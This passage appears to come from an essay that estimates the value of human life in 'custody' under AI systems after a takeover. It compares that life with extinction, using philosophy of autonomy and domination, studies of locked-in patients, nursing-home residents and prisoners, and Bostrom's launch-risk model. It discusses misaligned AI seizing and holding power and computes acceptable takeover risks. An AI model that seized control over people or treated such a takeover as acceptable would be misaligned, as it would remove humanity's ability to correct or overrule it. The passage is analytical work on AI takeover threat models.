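The argument is right that a person who loses the vote in an electorate of 100 million loses almost no power over the result. Billions of people already live under governments they can't vote out. But when only one person loses the vote, the government still has to satisfy the other voters, and that person benefits from whatever they secure. If everyone loses it, the government no longer has to satisfy anyone. Most of what a person gains from collective control comes from other people's use of it, so someone with almost no influence can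 still lose a great deal when everyone loses theirs.

Rulers also depend on the people they rule. The computer scientist David Duvenaud told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that Western states have treated people well for two or three centuries because the states needed them, and that freedom and private property were the best way to make an economy grow. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said. Even a dictator needs soldiers and taxpayers. A custodian whose machines do all the work needs neither, so people would have nothing to withhold if it treated them badly.

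The comparison with aristocrats leaves out a protection they had. They lost power to other humans, in societies that still needed laws to protect property and safety, and the people who enforced those laws also benefited from them. In AI custody, laws that protected humans would last only as long as the AIs chose to maintain them.

But being needed can also be dangerous. States that needed people have conscripted them and forced them to work. A custodian that wants nothing from people has no reason to exploit them, though it may neglect them.

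Human institutions can also correct their mistakes. Suppose that a bad policy lowers everyone's quality weight by 0.2. If people reverse it after ten years, someone alive throughout loses the equivalent of 2 ordinary years. If nobody can reverse it, a person with the average 44.8 years left loses about 9. The difference is 7 years, so if such a mistake has an even chance of happening, being unable to correct it deprives the average person of an expected 3.5 ordinary years, which lowers their average quality weight by about 0.08. A custodian that cared about people might correct its own mistakes, and human governments often leave theirs in place. But if the custodian were content with a bad policy, people in custody could do nothing about it. They also could not stop the custodian if it later decided to kill them, and that risk reduces the number of years they can expect to live.

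How much worse AI rulers would be than human ones also depends on the values of each. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, leans towards thinking that a takeover by a small group of humans would be worse than one by AI systems. People willing to seize the world are likely to be unusually selfish, and humans are more prone than AIs to sadism and revenge. Developers also try to train AIs to be kind and honest. But a takeover would suggest that this training at least partly failed, and AI values may vary more than human ones. Future systems may also be trained mostly on automated tasks that reward results rather than kindness.

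Davidson's note, which he describes as rough, compares AI rulers with human dictators, so it gives no reason to prefer custody to ordinary human government. Its point about sadism is still relevant to the quality of life in custody, because rulers who want people to suffer are the most likely to make life worse than death, though indifferent rulers can also make it very bad through neglect.

### What a contented captive might lack

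Under a kind custodian, people could keep their homes, jobs and friends, and seldom think about who governs them. Whether losing control would still make their lives worse depends on what makes a life go well.

According to hedonism, only pleasant and unpleasant experiences affect how well a person's life goes. Loss of control therefore makes a life worse to the extent that the fear, frustration or humiliation it causes outweighs any relief at no longer having to worry about politics. If AI systems took over without anyone noticing, and daily life continued as before, hedonism implies that nobody would lose anything. On desire theories, people's lives go better when they get what they want, so loss of control is a loss for anyone who wants humans to govern themselves, even if that person never learns that humans have lost control.

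Objective-list theories hold that some things are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. Friendship and knowledge are common examples, and many philosophers add autonomy, meaning roughly that people direct their own lives. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz described two imaginary people who lack autonomy. A man has fallen into a pit, where he has enough food but can decide only such things as when to eat and sleep. A woman shares a desert island with a fierce animal that constantly hunts her, so every choice she makes is about survival. Both make choices, but neither has the varied and worthwhile options that Raz thought autonomy requires, along with independence from coercion and manipulation.

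Life in a cramped shelter under AI guard would resemble the pit. Custody that left daily life intact would provide enough options, but it could still undermine autonomy if the AIs steered people's beliefs and wishes. Raz held that people in modern societies built around individual choice can prosper only by being autonomous, but that people elsewhere could lead worthwhile lives without autonomy and with much less choice.

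Thomas Hurka's "Why Value Autonomy?" (1987) gives a reason to value options that a person never takes. Someone who chooses one career from ten determines both that she will follow it and that she won't follow the other nine. Someone with only that career available determines less about her life, even if the two do the same work. On this account, removing any option takes away something of value. An AI custodian that banned a few weapons and abolished politics would remove few of the options that most people have in daily life, but one that assigned everyone's job would remove many.

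Martha Nussbaum gives collective control a more direct role. The last of her ten central capabilities is control over one's environment. Its material side includes holding property and seeking work on equal terms with others, and its political side is being able to take part effectively in political choices. Custody removes the political side however comfortable it is. Nussbaum thinks everyone is entitled to a minimum of each capability and that plenty of one can't make up for a lack of another. She therefore rejects adding capabilities up, which would make this loss a twentieth of the total if all ten counted equally and the political side were half of one. Her list sets out what a just society owes people. Someone who lacks one item has a claim of justice, but it doesn't follow that their life is bad overall.

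The best-known argument that contentment isn't enough for a good life comes from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. He expected most people to refuse to plug in for life, because they want to do things as well as feel that they are doing them. If he was right, a custodian could harm people by deceiving them pleasantly, for example by letting them win elections that decided nothing or arranging for AI readers to admire their novels. But people in custody could have real friends and bring up real children, which nobody in the tank can do.

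People may also refuse partly because they prefer the life they already have. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard reported in 2010 that when he asked students to imagine they had been in such a machine all along, nearly half chose to stay. Their answers suggest that people care less about contact with reality than the original thought experiment implies, though they don't show that people are indifferent to it.

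### Domination by a kind master

A contented captive may also lack freedom in a sense that doesn't depend on how many options they have. Under what Isaiah Berlin called negative liberty, people are free if nobody obstructs them. *Digital Domination* (2025) explains that in republican political theory, people are unfree if someone has the power to interfere with them, even if nobody uses that power.

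Philip Pettit, the leading contemporary defender of this theory, says that one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other could otherwise make. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the interfering party to respect the interests of those affected, as they understand them. Even a kind slaveholder who never gives an order dominates his slaves, because he could interfere arbitrarily if he chose to. A democratic law can interfere without dominating, because citizens can contest it.

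Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies this to AI. He argues that the pets of kind owners are still pets, in reply to the computer scientist Marvin Minsky's 1970 remark that, if humans were lucky, computers might keep them as pets. Even an AI that consulted people and did what they asked would dominate them unless they could resist it. Citizens can overthrow a government as a last resort, but a superintelligence could defeat any attempt to overthrow it. People would remain free only if it were unable to act against their interests, and Sparrow doubts that anyone could build a superintelligence with that limit.

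Domination can make people's lives worse in ways they feel, and hedonists can count these harms. Pettit asks whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or deference. Sparrow expects that people ruled by a superintelligence would instead try to please it, as dogs and cats try to please their owners. They might live in fear and find it hard to plan while worrying about how the AI would react.

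Suppose two people's lives are identical day by day, but one lives in a free society and the other under a custodian that could interfere at any time but never does. Republican theorists regard the second person as unfree. Critics who prefer the negative conception of freedom can reply that freedom depends on how likely interference is, so a power nobody will ever use doesn't reduce it. A third possibility is that the second person is unfree, and wronged, but doesn't have a worse life, in which case domination is an injustice that doesn't change q.

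Sparrow doesn't estimate how much worse domination would make a person's life, but he allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become AI's pets. This suggests that he doesn't see such a life as worthless, since people would hardly accept a worthless life for its benefits.

Luck (2024) argues in *Freedom, AI and God* that domination by the right kind of agent may not be bad. A perfectly good God could interfere in anyone's choices, and no one could remove God from power. By Sparrow's reasoning, people should therefore hope that God doesn't exist. Anyone who would welcome such a God has to reject part of that reasoning. The comparison is less persuasive to people who are willing to accept the conclusion about God. Also, a perfectly good being would be a much safer master than an AI that has seized the world.

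Luck also imagines that humans, corrupted by luxury, decide to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten them. A friendly AI able to overrule them stops the attack, and the outcome is better than if the AI had lacked that power. But the aliens get the benefit, and Luck admits that the outcome is not better for humanity's interests at the time. The example shows that domination can be right overall, but not that the people under it lose nothing.

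Parenting is a closer comparison. Luck cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents need some arbitrary power over their children, because a family without it could not give them the care and intimacy they need. The children are less free but better off. Adults don't need that kind of care, as Luck recognises, though they might need protection from war or disease. Luck wouldn't object to an AI that left people as free as possible and interfered only when it was right to, but isn't confident that a friendly AI would be like that.

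### The break-even point

For any one person, custody and extinction are equally good when q is zero, however many years that person has left.

To see how much the loss of control would have to cost to bring q that low, write

q = w − c

where w is the weight a year in custody would have if control made no difference to the person, and c is what they lose by not having it. Custody is no better than extinction for them only if c is at least as large as w. For a typical person whose material circumstances don't change, w is 1, so losing control would have to be as bad as everything else in an ordinary year is good. If food and housing also deteriorated until w was 0.6, a loss of 0.6 would be enough. If AI medicine and wealth raised w to 1.3, the loss would have to reach 1.3.

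Suppose losing autonomy reduces the value of each year by 0.3 of a typical year and nothing else changes. Each year in custody is then worth 0.7 of a typical year, and someone with 44.8 years left loses the equivalent of 13.4 typical years. If AIs spare everyone, the 372 billion remaining life-years are worth 260 billion typical years, a loss of 112 billion. A disaster that killed 30 per cent of people at random would cause the same loss. In an extinction, all 372 billion would be lost, more than three times as many.

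The table shows other values of c. The right-hand column assumes that 65 per cent of people survive the takeover, the average derived from Greenblatt's estimates.

| Cost of lost control, per year | Custody compared with extinction, if everyone survives (billion ordinary years) | If 65 per cent survive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 372 | 242 |
| 0.1 | 335 | 218 |
| 0.3 | 260 | 169 |
| 0.6 | 149 | 97 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
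| 1.2 | −74 | −48 |

If lack of control makes each survivor's life 30 per cent less valuable and 65 per cent of people survive, the retained share of value is 0.65 × 0.7, or about 46 per cent. The deaths in the takeover account for more of the loss than the lack of control does.

Custody could be worse than death for some people even if the average year in custody is worth living. Suppose a year of life is worth 1.1 for nine people in ten and 0.1 for the tenth, who is in constant pain, so the average is 1. If losing control lowers the value of everyone's years by 0.3, a year is worth 0.8 for the nine and −0.2 for the tenth, who would be better off dead than in custody. If it instead lowers the value by 30 per cent, a year is worth 0.77 for the nine and 0.07 for the tenth. The average is 0.7 in both cases. A fixed loss seems more realistic for fear or humiliation, which can add to other suffering.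 A proportional loss might suit someone who lives much as before but can achieve less.

The effect of losing autonomy also depends on whether the loss is the absence of something good or the presence of something bad. If autonomy is one good among several, losing it removes only what it contributed, so a life with enough friendship and pleasure stays above zero. The dead have no autonomy either, so its absence alone can't make extinction better. Loss of control can push a good life below zero only if domination is bad in itself, as pain is, and bad enough to outweigh the good that remains.

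### Whether life without liberty is worth living

Some people say that life without liberty isn't worth living. The American revolutionary Patrick Henry is remembered for declaring in 1775, "give me liberty or give me death". Under British rule, Henry and other prosperous colonists had a great deal of personal freedom but no representation in Parliament. Read literally, his words imply that even a comfortable life in AI custody might not be worth living.

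People who would risk death for liberty don't have to think that life without it is worthless. Suppose a year without liberty is worth 0.7 of a free one. If a rebel will either be killed or live free, rebelling is better on average than submitting when the risk of death is below 30 per cent. Many rebels also fight for the freedom of their children and neighbours, which gives them a reason to accept even greater risks. Their courage is evidence that liberty is very valuable, but that is consistent with life without it keeping 70 per cent of its value.

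Someone who thinks liberty matters more than any amount of comfort could rank every free life above every unfree one and still rank most unfree lives above death. Putting liberty first therefore doesn't determine which lives are worse than death.

Few people would accept that most people in history had lives no better than death, that people living under dictatorships now have such lives too, and that saving one of them from drowning would do that person no good. All of this follows if a life needs a share in collective control to be worth living.

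A more careful version of the claim is that liberty is a condition of other goods rather than one good among many. Forced work isn't much of an achievement, and a forced marriage may lack most of what makes marriage valuable. If everything good in life depended on liberty in this way, q would fall to zero without it. Custody would then be as bad as extinction, but no worse unless it also brought suffering.

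The examples are convincing because they involve personal freedom. An achievement or a marriage doesn't become worthless because the government ignores the people involved. Some goods, such as relief from pain or the pleasure of a meal with friends, don't seem to depend on either personal or political freedom. The claim therefore counts somewhat against custody that controls people's work, relationships and movements, but very little against custody that removes only their say in how the world is run.

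Some people might still find life under AI rule worse than death, however gentle it was. Suppose a year in custody would be worth −1 for 5 per cent of people and 0.7 for everyone else, and both groups have the same number of years left. A year in custody is then worth 0.615 on average, and if AIs spare everyone, custody is better than extinction by the equivalent of 229 billion ordinary years. At those values, the total value of custody would fall to zero if 41 per cent of people found it worse than death.

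## Evidence from people who live with little control

Nobody has lived in AI custody, so an estimate of its quality weight has to rely on evidence from people whose lives are restricted in other ways. Most of the people researchers have studied lost personal freedom rather than a share in collective control, which makes the evidence more informative about harsh custody than gentle custody.

### People who can move only their eyes

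Locked-in syndrome usually follows a stroke in the brainstem. Patients are fully conscious but can't speak or move their limbs, and many communicate by blinking. They depend on other people for almost everything.

Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues (2011) wrote to 168 members of the French association for people with locked-in syndrome for *A survey on self-assessed well-being in a cohort of chronic locked-in syndrome*. Ninety-one replied, and 65 of them rated their own well-being. According to the review *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*, 72 per cent of the 65 said they were happy and 82 per cent were satisfied with their personal relationships. Only 21 per cent spent most of the day on activities they considered important. Fifty-eight per cent said they would not want doctors to resuscitate them after a cardiac arrest, and 7 per cent wished for euthanasia.

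The patients rated themselves from −5 (as bad as the worst period of their lives) to +5 (as good as the best period before the illness). The median was +3 in the happy group and −4 in the unhappy group. A negative score doesn't show that someone would prefer death, because zero on this scale isn't the point at which life is no better than death. Even so, the gap between the groups is a reason not to rely on the average.

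The people who replied were probably better off than those who didn't. Medical Xpress' *'Locked-in' patients happier than thought* (2011) reports that two-thirds of respondents had a partner and lived at home, and Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Un patient sur deux tolère bien son locked syndrome* adds that the survey under-represented the patients who suffer most. If everyone who gave no rating was unhappy, only 28 per cent of the 168 were happy. That assumption is extreme, but the survey can't rule it out.

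In *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome*, Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues (2015) followed patients from the same association over six years. They sent questionnaires to 197 people in 2007 and got 67 back, then heard from 39 of those again in 2013. Among the 30 patients who rated their quality of life in both years, the rating was stable for 10, higher for 11 and lower for 9. In 2007 the median rating was 1.5, but a quarter of patients rated themselves at −3 or below, and 27 per cent of the larger group had suicidal thoughts.

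Patients whose physical condition worsened did not rate their lives significantly lower in 2013 than the others. Communication seemed to matter more, since patients who used a yes-no code gave a median rating of 2, compared with 3 for those who didn't, though this difference disappeared after adjustment for suicidal thoughts. Patients who could drive an electric wheelchair in 2007 tended to rate their lives higher six years later, but the sample was so small that this could be chance.

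These patients resemble people whom a custodian feeds and protects but who can do very little, as in a crowded shelter. Their physical confinement is much worse than in most forms of custody we can imagine. But they are confined by illness rather than by another agent's will, and many have carers who love them and laws that protect them. The surveys therefore show that many people can find life good with almost no independence, but they don't measure the harm of domination.

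### Trading time for health

Health economists also use a method called the time trade-off, in which they ask patients how much life they would give up to be well. If someone regards 12 months in their present state as equal to 9 months in excellent health, the present state gets a weight of 9/12, or 0.75.

In *Health values of hospitalized patients 80 years or older* (Tsevat, Dawson and colleagues, 1998), 414 patients in American teaching hospitals on average equated a year in their current health with 9.7 months in excellent health, a weight of 0.81. About 41 per cent would give up no time, and another 28 per cent would give up at most a month. About 6 per cent would have accepted two weeks or less of excellent health in place of the year. Family members and others who might have to decide for the patients expected them to give up more time than the patients said they would.

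*Health values of the seriously ill* (Tsevat, Cook and colleagues, 1995), an earlier study of 1,438 seriously ill adults, found a slightly lower average of 8.8 months. Older Americans living in the community valued imperfect health lower still, equating 10 years of it with 6.86 years of perfect health in Ayalon and King-Kallimanis's *Trading years for perfect health* (2010). The comparison is loose because the questions covered different lengths of time, and someone with a year to live may be less willing to give up a month than someone offered ten years.

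People may also refuse to trade away years for reasons other than having a good life. The review *What Makes the Time Tradeoff Tick?* cites findings from five research groups that people who care more about prolonging life trade away fewer years. A patient who wants to live no matter what, perhaps for religious reasons or out of fear of dying, would get a weight of 1 however unpleasant each day was.

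Answers to other questions are more mixed. *Assessment of Self-reported Prognostic Expectations of People Undergoing Dialysis* reports that 84 per cent of 996 American patients would definitely or probably want resuscitation, but 48 per cent would put relief from pain and discomfort ahead of a longer life. *Social and clinical determinants of preferences and their achievement* reports that only 3 per cent of 138 older people receiving palliative care in London, Dublin and New York ranked extending life above its quality. People can want to stay alive and still be willing to give up some time to avoid suffering.

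Most of the hospital patients had lost health and some independence, but they could still refuse treatment and many would go home. Their answers are more useful for estimating the effect of frailty and poor medical care in custody than for estimating the effect of having no say.

### Whether people would rather die than enter a nursing home

A nursing home is closer to an institution run by a custodian, because staff decide when residents eat, wash and go out. In a 1997 study by Mattimore and colleagues, interviewers asked 3,262 seriously ill patients in five American hospitals how willing they would be to live permanently in a nursing home. Thirty per cent said they would rather die, 26 per cent were very unwilling, and about as many were at least somewhat willing.

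Interviewers in Australia asked 194 women aged 75 or over to imagine losing their independence and moving into a nursing home after a bad hip fracture. Eighty per cent said they would rather be dead.

Most of the people who gave these answers were imagining life in a nursing home, not living in one. If their forecasts were accurate, confinement in an institution would make life worse than death for a large minority of people, and perhaps for most. But they were also thinking of what tends to come with a nursing home, including incontinence, dementia, the loss of their own home and the cost to their families. A custodian that moved healthy people into supervised housing would impose only some of these.

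Such judgements can change within months. *Elderly people's decisions about end-of-life medical treatment may change over time* describes a study in which 50 older people rated imagined states of ill health twice, 5 to 16 months apart. Their views about which states were worse than death were only moderately stable. Saying "I would rather die" is therefore a more reliable sign of strong dislike than of what someone would choose once in that state.

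### Experiments with control inside an institution

Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin tried to vary how much control residents of a Connecticut nursing home had over their days, as they describe in *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976). The administrator told residents on one floor that they were responsible for their own lives, let them choose a plant to look after and had them pick a night to watch a film. On another floor, he stressed that the staff were responsible for residents' happiness. Those residents also got a plant, but nurses watered it, and staff assigned the film night.

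Three weeks later, nurses who didn't know the purpose of the experiment judged that 93 per cent of residents on the first floor had improved, compared with 21 per cent on the second. After 18 months, 7 of 47 residents in the first group had died, and 13 of 44 in the second. If such small choices halved the death rate, losing all control could be extremely harmful.

The experiment is too weak to support that conclusion. Langer and Rodin assigned each treatment to a single floor, according to the World Database of Happiness entry *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)*, so a kinder nurse on one floor could have produced the same result. Only 45 people answered the happiness question, and 51 per cent of the sample did not. The psychologist James Coyne criticised the small sample and loose controls, and McKnight's *Did a crackpot give a keynote speech at last month's LeadingAge conference?* reports his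 point that a later erratum left the result "only marginally" significant. Deaths were 7 of 47 in one group and 13 of 44 in the other, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eleven.

Attempts to repeat the result have also been small. In 1983, Banziger and Roush divided 40 residents of an Ohio home into three groups of about 13 and gave one group bird feeders to keep filled (World Database of Happiness, *Study Banziger & Roush (1983)*). They reported benefits for that group.

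Richard Schulz's experiment bears more directly on the loss of control. In 1976 he reported that nursing-home residents did better if they could decide when student volunteers visited them, or at least knew when to expect a visit. After the visits stopped, Schulz and Barbara Hanusa followed up the same residents and found that those who had gained most had declined sharply, while the others had not. The sample was again about 40 people, so the result is only suggestive. If it holds, gaining control and then losing it may be worse than never having had it, and people entering AI custody would be in that position.

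All three experiments varied personal control and left the institution in charge. They suggest that a custodian who wanted people to do well could improve their lives by letting them make ordinary decisions, even if they had no share in government.

### Prisoners

Imprisonment is the nearest human parallel to custody that controls where people live and what they do. In 2012, Fazel and Seewald combined studies of 33,588 prisoners in 24 countries and found major depression in about 10 per cent of men and 14 per cent of women. Those rates are well above those in the general population, although many prisoners were ill or addicted before they were imprisoned. Most prisoners did not have major depression, but someone can be very unhappy without meeting the criteria for it.

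Suicide is also more common in prison. In 2017 Fazel and colleagues compared 24 high-income countries and found that imprisoned men killed themselves at least three times as often as men of similar age outside. The highest national rates were above 100 per 100,000 prisoners a year. A low absolute rate is weak evidence that other prisoners find life worth living, because guards remove the means of suicide and many miserable people never attempt it.

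Long prison sentences tend to be hardest at the beginning. Edward Zamble followed 25 long-term prisoners in Canada for about seven years and reported in 1992 that their distress had decreased. Hulley, Crewe and Wright surveyed 313 people in England and Wales who were given long life sentences when young. Those further into their sentences rated their problems as less severe. The survey compared different people at one time, so those sentenced in different decades may also have differed in other ways.

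Prison combines loss of freedom with separation from family, violence from other prisoners and public disgrace. A custodian that kept households together would avoid much of this. But prisoners also have some advantages, since many expect to leave, and courts and relatives outside can object if guards mistreat them. People in AI custody would have nobody outside to object for them.

### Life imprisonment or execution

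Defendants who face the death penalty sometimes have a choice between death and permanent confinement. In the United States, they often plead guilty in exchange for life without parole. In 2003 Gary Ridgway admitted to 48 murders under such an agreement.

In December 2024 President Biden commuted the sentences of 37 of the 40 men on federal death row to life without parole. Two of the 37 asked a court to block the change, but even they were not asking to die. They said they were innocent and that their appeals would get closer scrutiny under a death sentence.

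Some prisoners do choose execution. About a tenth of the people executed in the United States since 1977 were "volunteers" who had given up their remaining appeals. Bostrom cites research that only 16 per cent of American death sentences end in execution, after an average wait of about 22 years. If volunteers account for a tenth of those executions, fewer than 2 in 100 people sentenced to death have died this way. Others tried to give up their appeals and then changed their minds.

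The volunteers' choices are hard to interpret. The lawyer John Blume reported in 2005 that 88 per cent of them had a history of mental illness or substance abuse. Many spent most of the day alone in a cell awaiting execution, which is worse than an ordinary life sentence. The majority who continue to appeal don't clearly prefer confinement to death either, since an appeal may set them free. Plea agreements provide better evidence that most people who face the choice prefer life in prison to execution, although fear of the execution itself may explain part of that preference.

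In 2007, 310 of the nearly 1,300 people serving life sentences in Italy said the opposite. In a letter to the country's president, they asked for the return of the death penalty, saying they were tired of dying a little every day. They were also protesting against life sentences, and they risked nothing by signing a letter that was unlikely to succeed. Even so, nearly a quarter of prisoners serving life were willing to say publicly that their sentence was worse than death.

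### Feeling free, country by country

Surveys of whole populations avoid the special circumstances of illness and punishment. The *World Happiness Report* uses the Gallup World Poll, in which people rate their lives from 0 (the worst possible life for them) to 10 (the best possible). They also say whether they are satisfied with their freedom to choose what they do with their lives.

In the 2026 edition, *International evidence on happiness and social media* (Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues) compares average ratings in 155 countries from 2005 to 2025. It uses six factors to explain the differences: income, healthy life expectancy, having someone to count on, freedom, generosity and perceived corruption. With the other five held constant, a country where everyone is satisfied with their freedom has an average rating 1.546 points higher than one where nobody is. The standard error is 0.297,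 which gives a 95 per cent range of about 0.96 to 2.13.

In the median country, 82 per cent of adults were satisfied with their freedom in 2025, according to Gallup's *People Worldwide More Satisfied With Their Freedom in Life* (2026). If that share fell to zero, the average rating would fall by 0.82 × 1.546, or 1.27 points. The share of life's value lost depends on the neutral level, the rating below which a life is worse than death. The table again uses an assumed average rating of 5.5.

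| Neutral level | Points above neutral today | Share lost if nobody felt free | Share lost, using the 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 23% | 14–32% |
| 2 | 3.5 | 36% | 23–50% |
| 5 | 0.5 | More than all of it | More than all of it |

If the neutral level is 2, a year without any sense of freedom would keep about 64 per cent of its value. Helliwell and colleagues also estimate a smaller effect of 0.734 points when they hold people's emotions constant. That figure leaves out whatever freedom contributes by making life more enjoyable, so it understates the total loss.

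The calculation is only an illustration, because it extends a pattern far beyond the data. No country has a share of people satisfied with their freedom that is near zero. Even in Greece, which is among the lowest, the share is 48 per cent. A fall from 82 per cent to the Greek level would mean a loss of about half a point, or 15 per cent of the value above a neutral level of 2, but the last percentage points lost on the way to zero might do much more harm than the first.

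The figures are also correlations. People may feel freer because they are happy, and countries where people feel free may have other advantages that the six factors miss. A person's mood could affect both answers, but Helliwell and colleagues largely ruled this out by using half of each country's respondents to predict the other half's ratings, which changed the estimates by less than 6 per cent.

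Gallup's question is about personal freedom rather than collective control. In Vietnam, Cambodia, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, more than 90 per cent of people say they are satisfied with their freedom, although these countries score very low on political rights. Gallup warns that people in such countries may feel pressure to say so. It also finds that satisfaction with freedom is associated with having enough money. If the answers are even roughly honest, custody that left people prosperous and free to run their own lives might only slightly lower the share who are satisfied.

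Afghanistan is closer to the opposite case, since an armed movement took power there in 2021 and sharply restricted women's work, schooling and movement. The average rating fell by almost 2.7 points between the 2013 and 2026 reports, to 1.45. War and economic collapse explain much of the fall. In the latest survey men averaged 1.63 and women 1.26, whereas there was no significant difference between them in the 2013 report. Men and women live through the same economic collapse, so the gap of 0.37 points roughly indicates how much the additional restrictions lowered women's ratings. It may understate the harm, because the restrictions on women also hurt their husbands, fathers and sons, and the new rulers restricted men as well.

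Afghans rate their lives below 2 on average. Anyone who sets the neutral level at 2 must accept that the average person in Afghanistan would be better off dead. A neutral level nearer 1 or 0 avoids this conclusion and makes the proportional loss from unfreedom smaller.

### Adaptation

People usually expect a restricted life to be worse than those living it report. In *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome*, Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama (2023) note that patients report a better quality of life than carers and relatives assume. Tsevat, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Long Life Rates Over Health, Aged Say*, says people are reluctant to give up years of life for better health because they tend to adapt to conditions that once seemed unbearable.

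People who seem to have adapted may have lowered their standards without their lives improving, which Rousseau and colleagues call response shift. A patient may give +3 to a life they would once have rated −1, or may stop caring about sport and start caring more about conversation. The change in priorities could be a real improvement, since the patient now gets more of what matters to them, but a change in how they use the numbers could not.

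Riis and colleagues reduced this problem in 2005 by asking 49 dialysis patients and 49 healthy people about their mood at moments throughout the day. Dialysis ties patients to a machine for hours several times a week, yet the two groups reported similar moods. The healthy people expected patients to feel much worse than the patients reported. Changed standards affect reports of momentary mood less than judgements about life as a whole, but mood reports may miss losses that people notice only on reflection.

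But people do not always adapt completely. Richard Lucas used German and British surveys that had questioned the same people for years before and after they became disabled. In 2007 he reported that their life satisfaction fell by 0.40 to 1.27 standard deviations, depending on the severity of the disability, and recovered little afterwards. If a standard deviation is about 2 points on a scale from 0 to 10, that is a loss of 0.8 to 2.5 points. This is stronger evidence than a survey of patients alone, because it compares people's answers with their own earlier ones.

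Selection also biases the surveys of survivors towards favourable results. Rousseau and colleagues cite a study in which 87 per cent of patients whose locked-in syndrome came from a stroke or similar cause died within four months. Some other patients refuse treatment, and the unhappiest may not join an association or answer its letters. AI custody would include everyone who survived the takeover, whether or not they could cope.

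The estimate depends heavily on whether it uses people's predictions about a life with little control or reports from people living one. Suppose, as before, that a year in custody is worth −1 to those who find it worse than death and 0.7 to everyone else. In the study of hospital patients, 30 per cent said they would rather die than live in a nursing home. If the same share found custody worse than death, the average weight would be 0.19, and with everyone spared, the 372 billion life-years would be worth 71 billion ordinary years. Among locked-in patients, 7 per cent wished for euthanasia. With that share, the average weight would be 0.58 and the total would be 216 billion ordinary years.

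The higher figure is probably more accurate for custody with decent conditions, because it comes from people living in the state they describe. But counting only people who want euthanasia misses those who suffer badly without asking to die, and selection lowers the number further. For prison-like custody, the Italian letter suggests a share closer to the predictions.

Adaptation also takes time, and older people have less of it. Suppose each year in custody is worth 0.2 for the first five years and 0.7 afterwards. Someone with the average 44.8 years left then gets an overall weight of 0.64, while a 75-year-old with 12 years left gets 0.49.

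## What follows for accepting or averting takeover risk

People who count only those now alive might accept a large risk from superintelligent AI if success would let everyone live much longer. How large a risk they should accept depends partly on what they would have left after a failed launch, and therefore on the value of custody. In a working paper on when to launch superintelligence, circulating by February 2026, Bostrom calculates the risk for existing people and compares a launch to dangerous surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone now alive will die without it. In that analogy, custody is an operation that fails but leaves some patients alive.

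### Launching now or never

In the simplest model, the choice is to launch superintelligence now or never. Without it, people have 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, they have 1,400. If it fails, everyone dies immediately. If the chance of failure is x, launching gives (1 − x) × 1,400 expected years, which is more than 40 when x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent.

Bostrom also allows for the quality of those years. Let L be years and q their quality, with 0 marking life without superintelligence and 1 life after a successful launch. Launching then raises quality-adjusted life expectancy if

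x < 1 − q₀L₀ ÷ q₁L₁

If life after success is twice as good as life now, the threshold is 98.6 per cent. The number of extra years affects the threshold more than quality of life does. If success adds only 20 years, the threshold is 33 per cent, or 67 per cent if life is also twice as good.

These figures are for human extinction. Some people might survive misaligned superintelligence, so Bostrom thinks the highest tolerable probability of that outcome could be greater, "plausibly as high as 100%". In one footnote, he allows the expected fraction of people who die to be used in place of the probability of doom. In another, he cites Katja Grace, Paul Christiano and Ryan Greenblatt, whose estimates of deaths in a takeover allow for many survivors.

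If some people survive a misaligned launch, the threshold rises above 97 per cent. Whether it reaches 100 depends on how long and how well the survivors live. Replacing the probability of extinction in the formula with the expected fraction who die gives every survivor 1,400 years. A launch that was certain to be misaligned and killed half of all people would then leave an average of 700 years each, far more than the 40 they have without it. Survivors who grow old in custody and die at the usual age get much less than 1,400 years.

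### Adding custody to the model

Suppose that a misaligned launch always leads to a takeover, and that a takeover leaves existing people v quality-adjusted years on average, counting the dead as zero. Launching with a takeover risk of p then gives (1 − p) × q₁L₁ + p × v. Setting this equal to q₀L₀, the value of never launching, gives the highest acceptable risk:

p = (q₁L₁ − q₀L₀) ÷ (q₁L₁ − v)

If v is zero, this formula is the same as Bostrom's. If half of all people survive and live another 40 years at a quality weight of 0.7, v is 0.5 × 40 × 0.7, or 14. The threshold then rises from 97.1 per cent to 1,360/1,386, or 98.1 per cent. If success brings only 60 years, the threshold rises from 33 per cent to 20/46, or 43 per cent.

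Custody lowers the chance of success needed to justify a launch from 2.9 per cent to 1.9, which is only one percentage point but about a third of the original figure. When success brings very long lives, the proportional drop is nearly equal to the retained share, here 14/40 or 35 per cent. The required chance was already low without custody because the gain from success is so large.

The gain from longer lives is smaller if people care less about distant years. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, 40 years count as 18 and 1,400 count as only 33, because the later centuries count for almost nothing. The table also includes a case in which extra years lose value at the rate Bostrom takes from health economics.

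| Life after a successful launch | Highest acceptable risk if a takeover kills everyone | Highest acceptable risk if half survive in custody |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97% | 98% |
| 1,400 years, extra years losing value | 93% | 95% |
| 1,400 years, discounted at 3% | 44% | 55% |
| 60 years | 33% | 43% |
| 60 years, discounted at 3% | 15% | 22% |

Discounting changes the threshold far more than custody does. Custody matters most in the lower rows, where success is worth only a little more than ordinary life, so the value of failure has a larger effect on the threshold.

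All of these figures depend on the survivors' lives being worth living. Several readers who debated the paper with Bostrom online objected that he had left out outcomes worse than death, such as inescapable servitude. If a takeover spared everyone for 40 years at a weight of −1, v would be −40, and the threshold would be 94 per cent with 1,400-year lives after success and 20 per cent with 60-year lives. Medicine that prolongs good lives could also prolong terrible ones, and 1,400 years at −1 would lower the 94 per cent threshold to 49 per cent. A small chance of very long suffering can therefore outweigh all the value that ordinary custody adds.

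### When a certain takeover would be acceptable

The threshold reaches 100 per cent only if v is at least q₀L₀, meaning that custody is at least as good for existing people as never launching. They would then lose nothing on average even if a takeover were certain.

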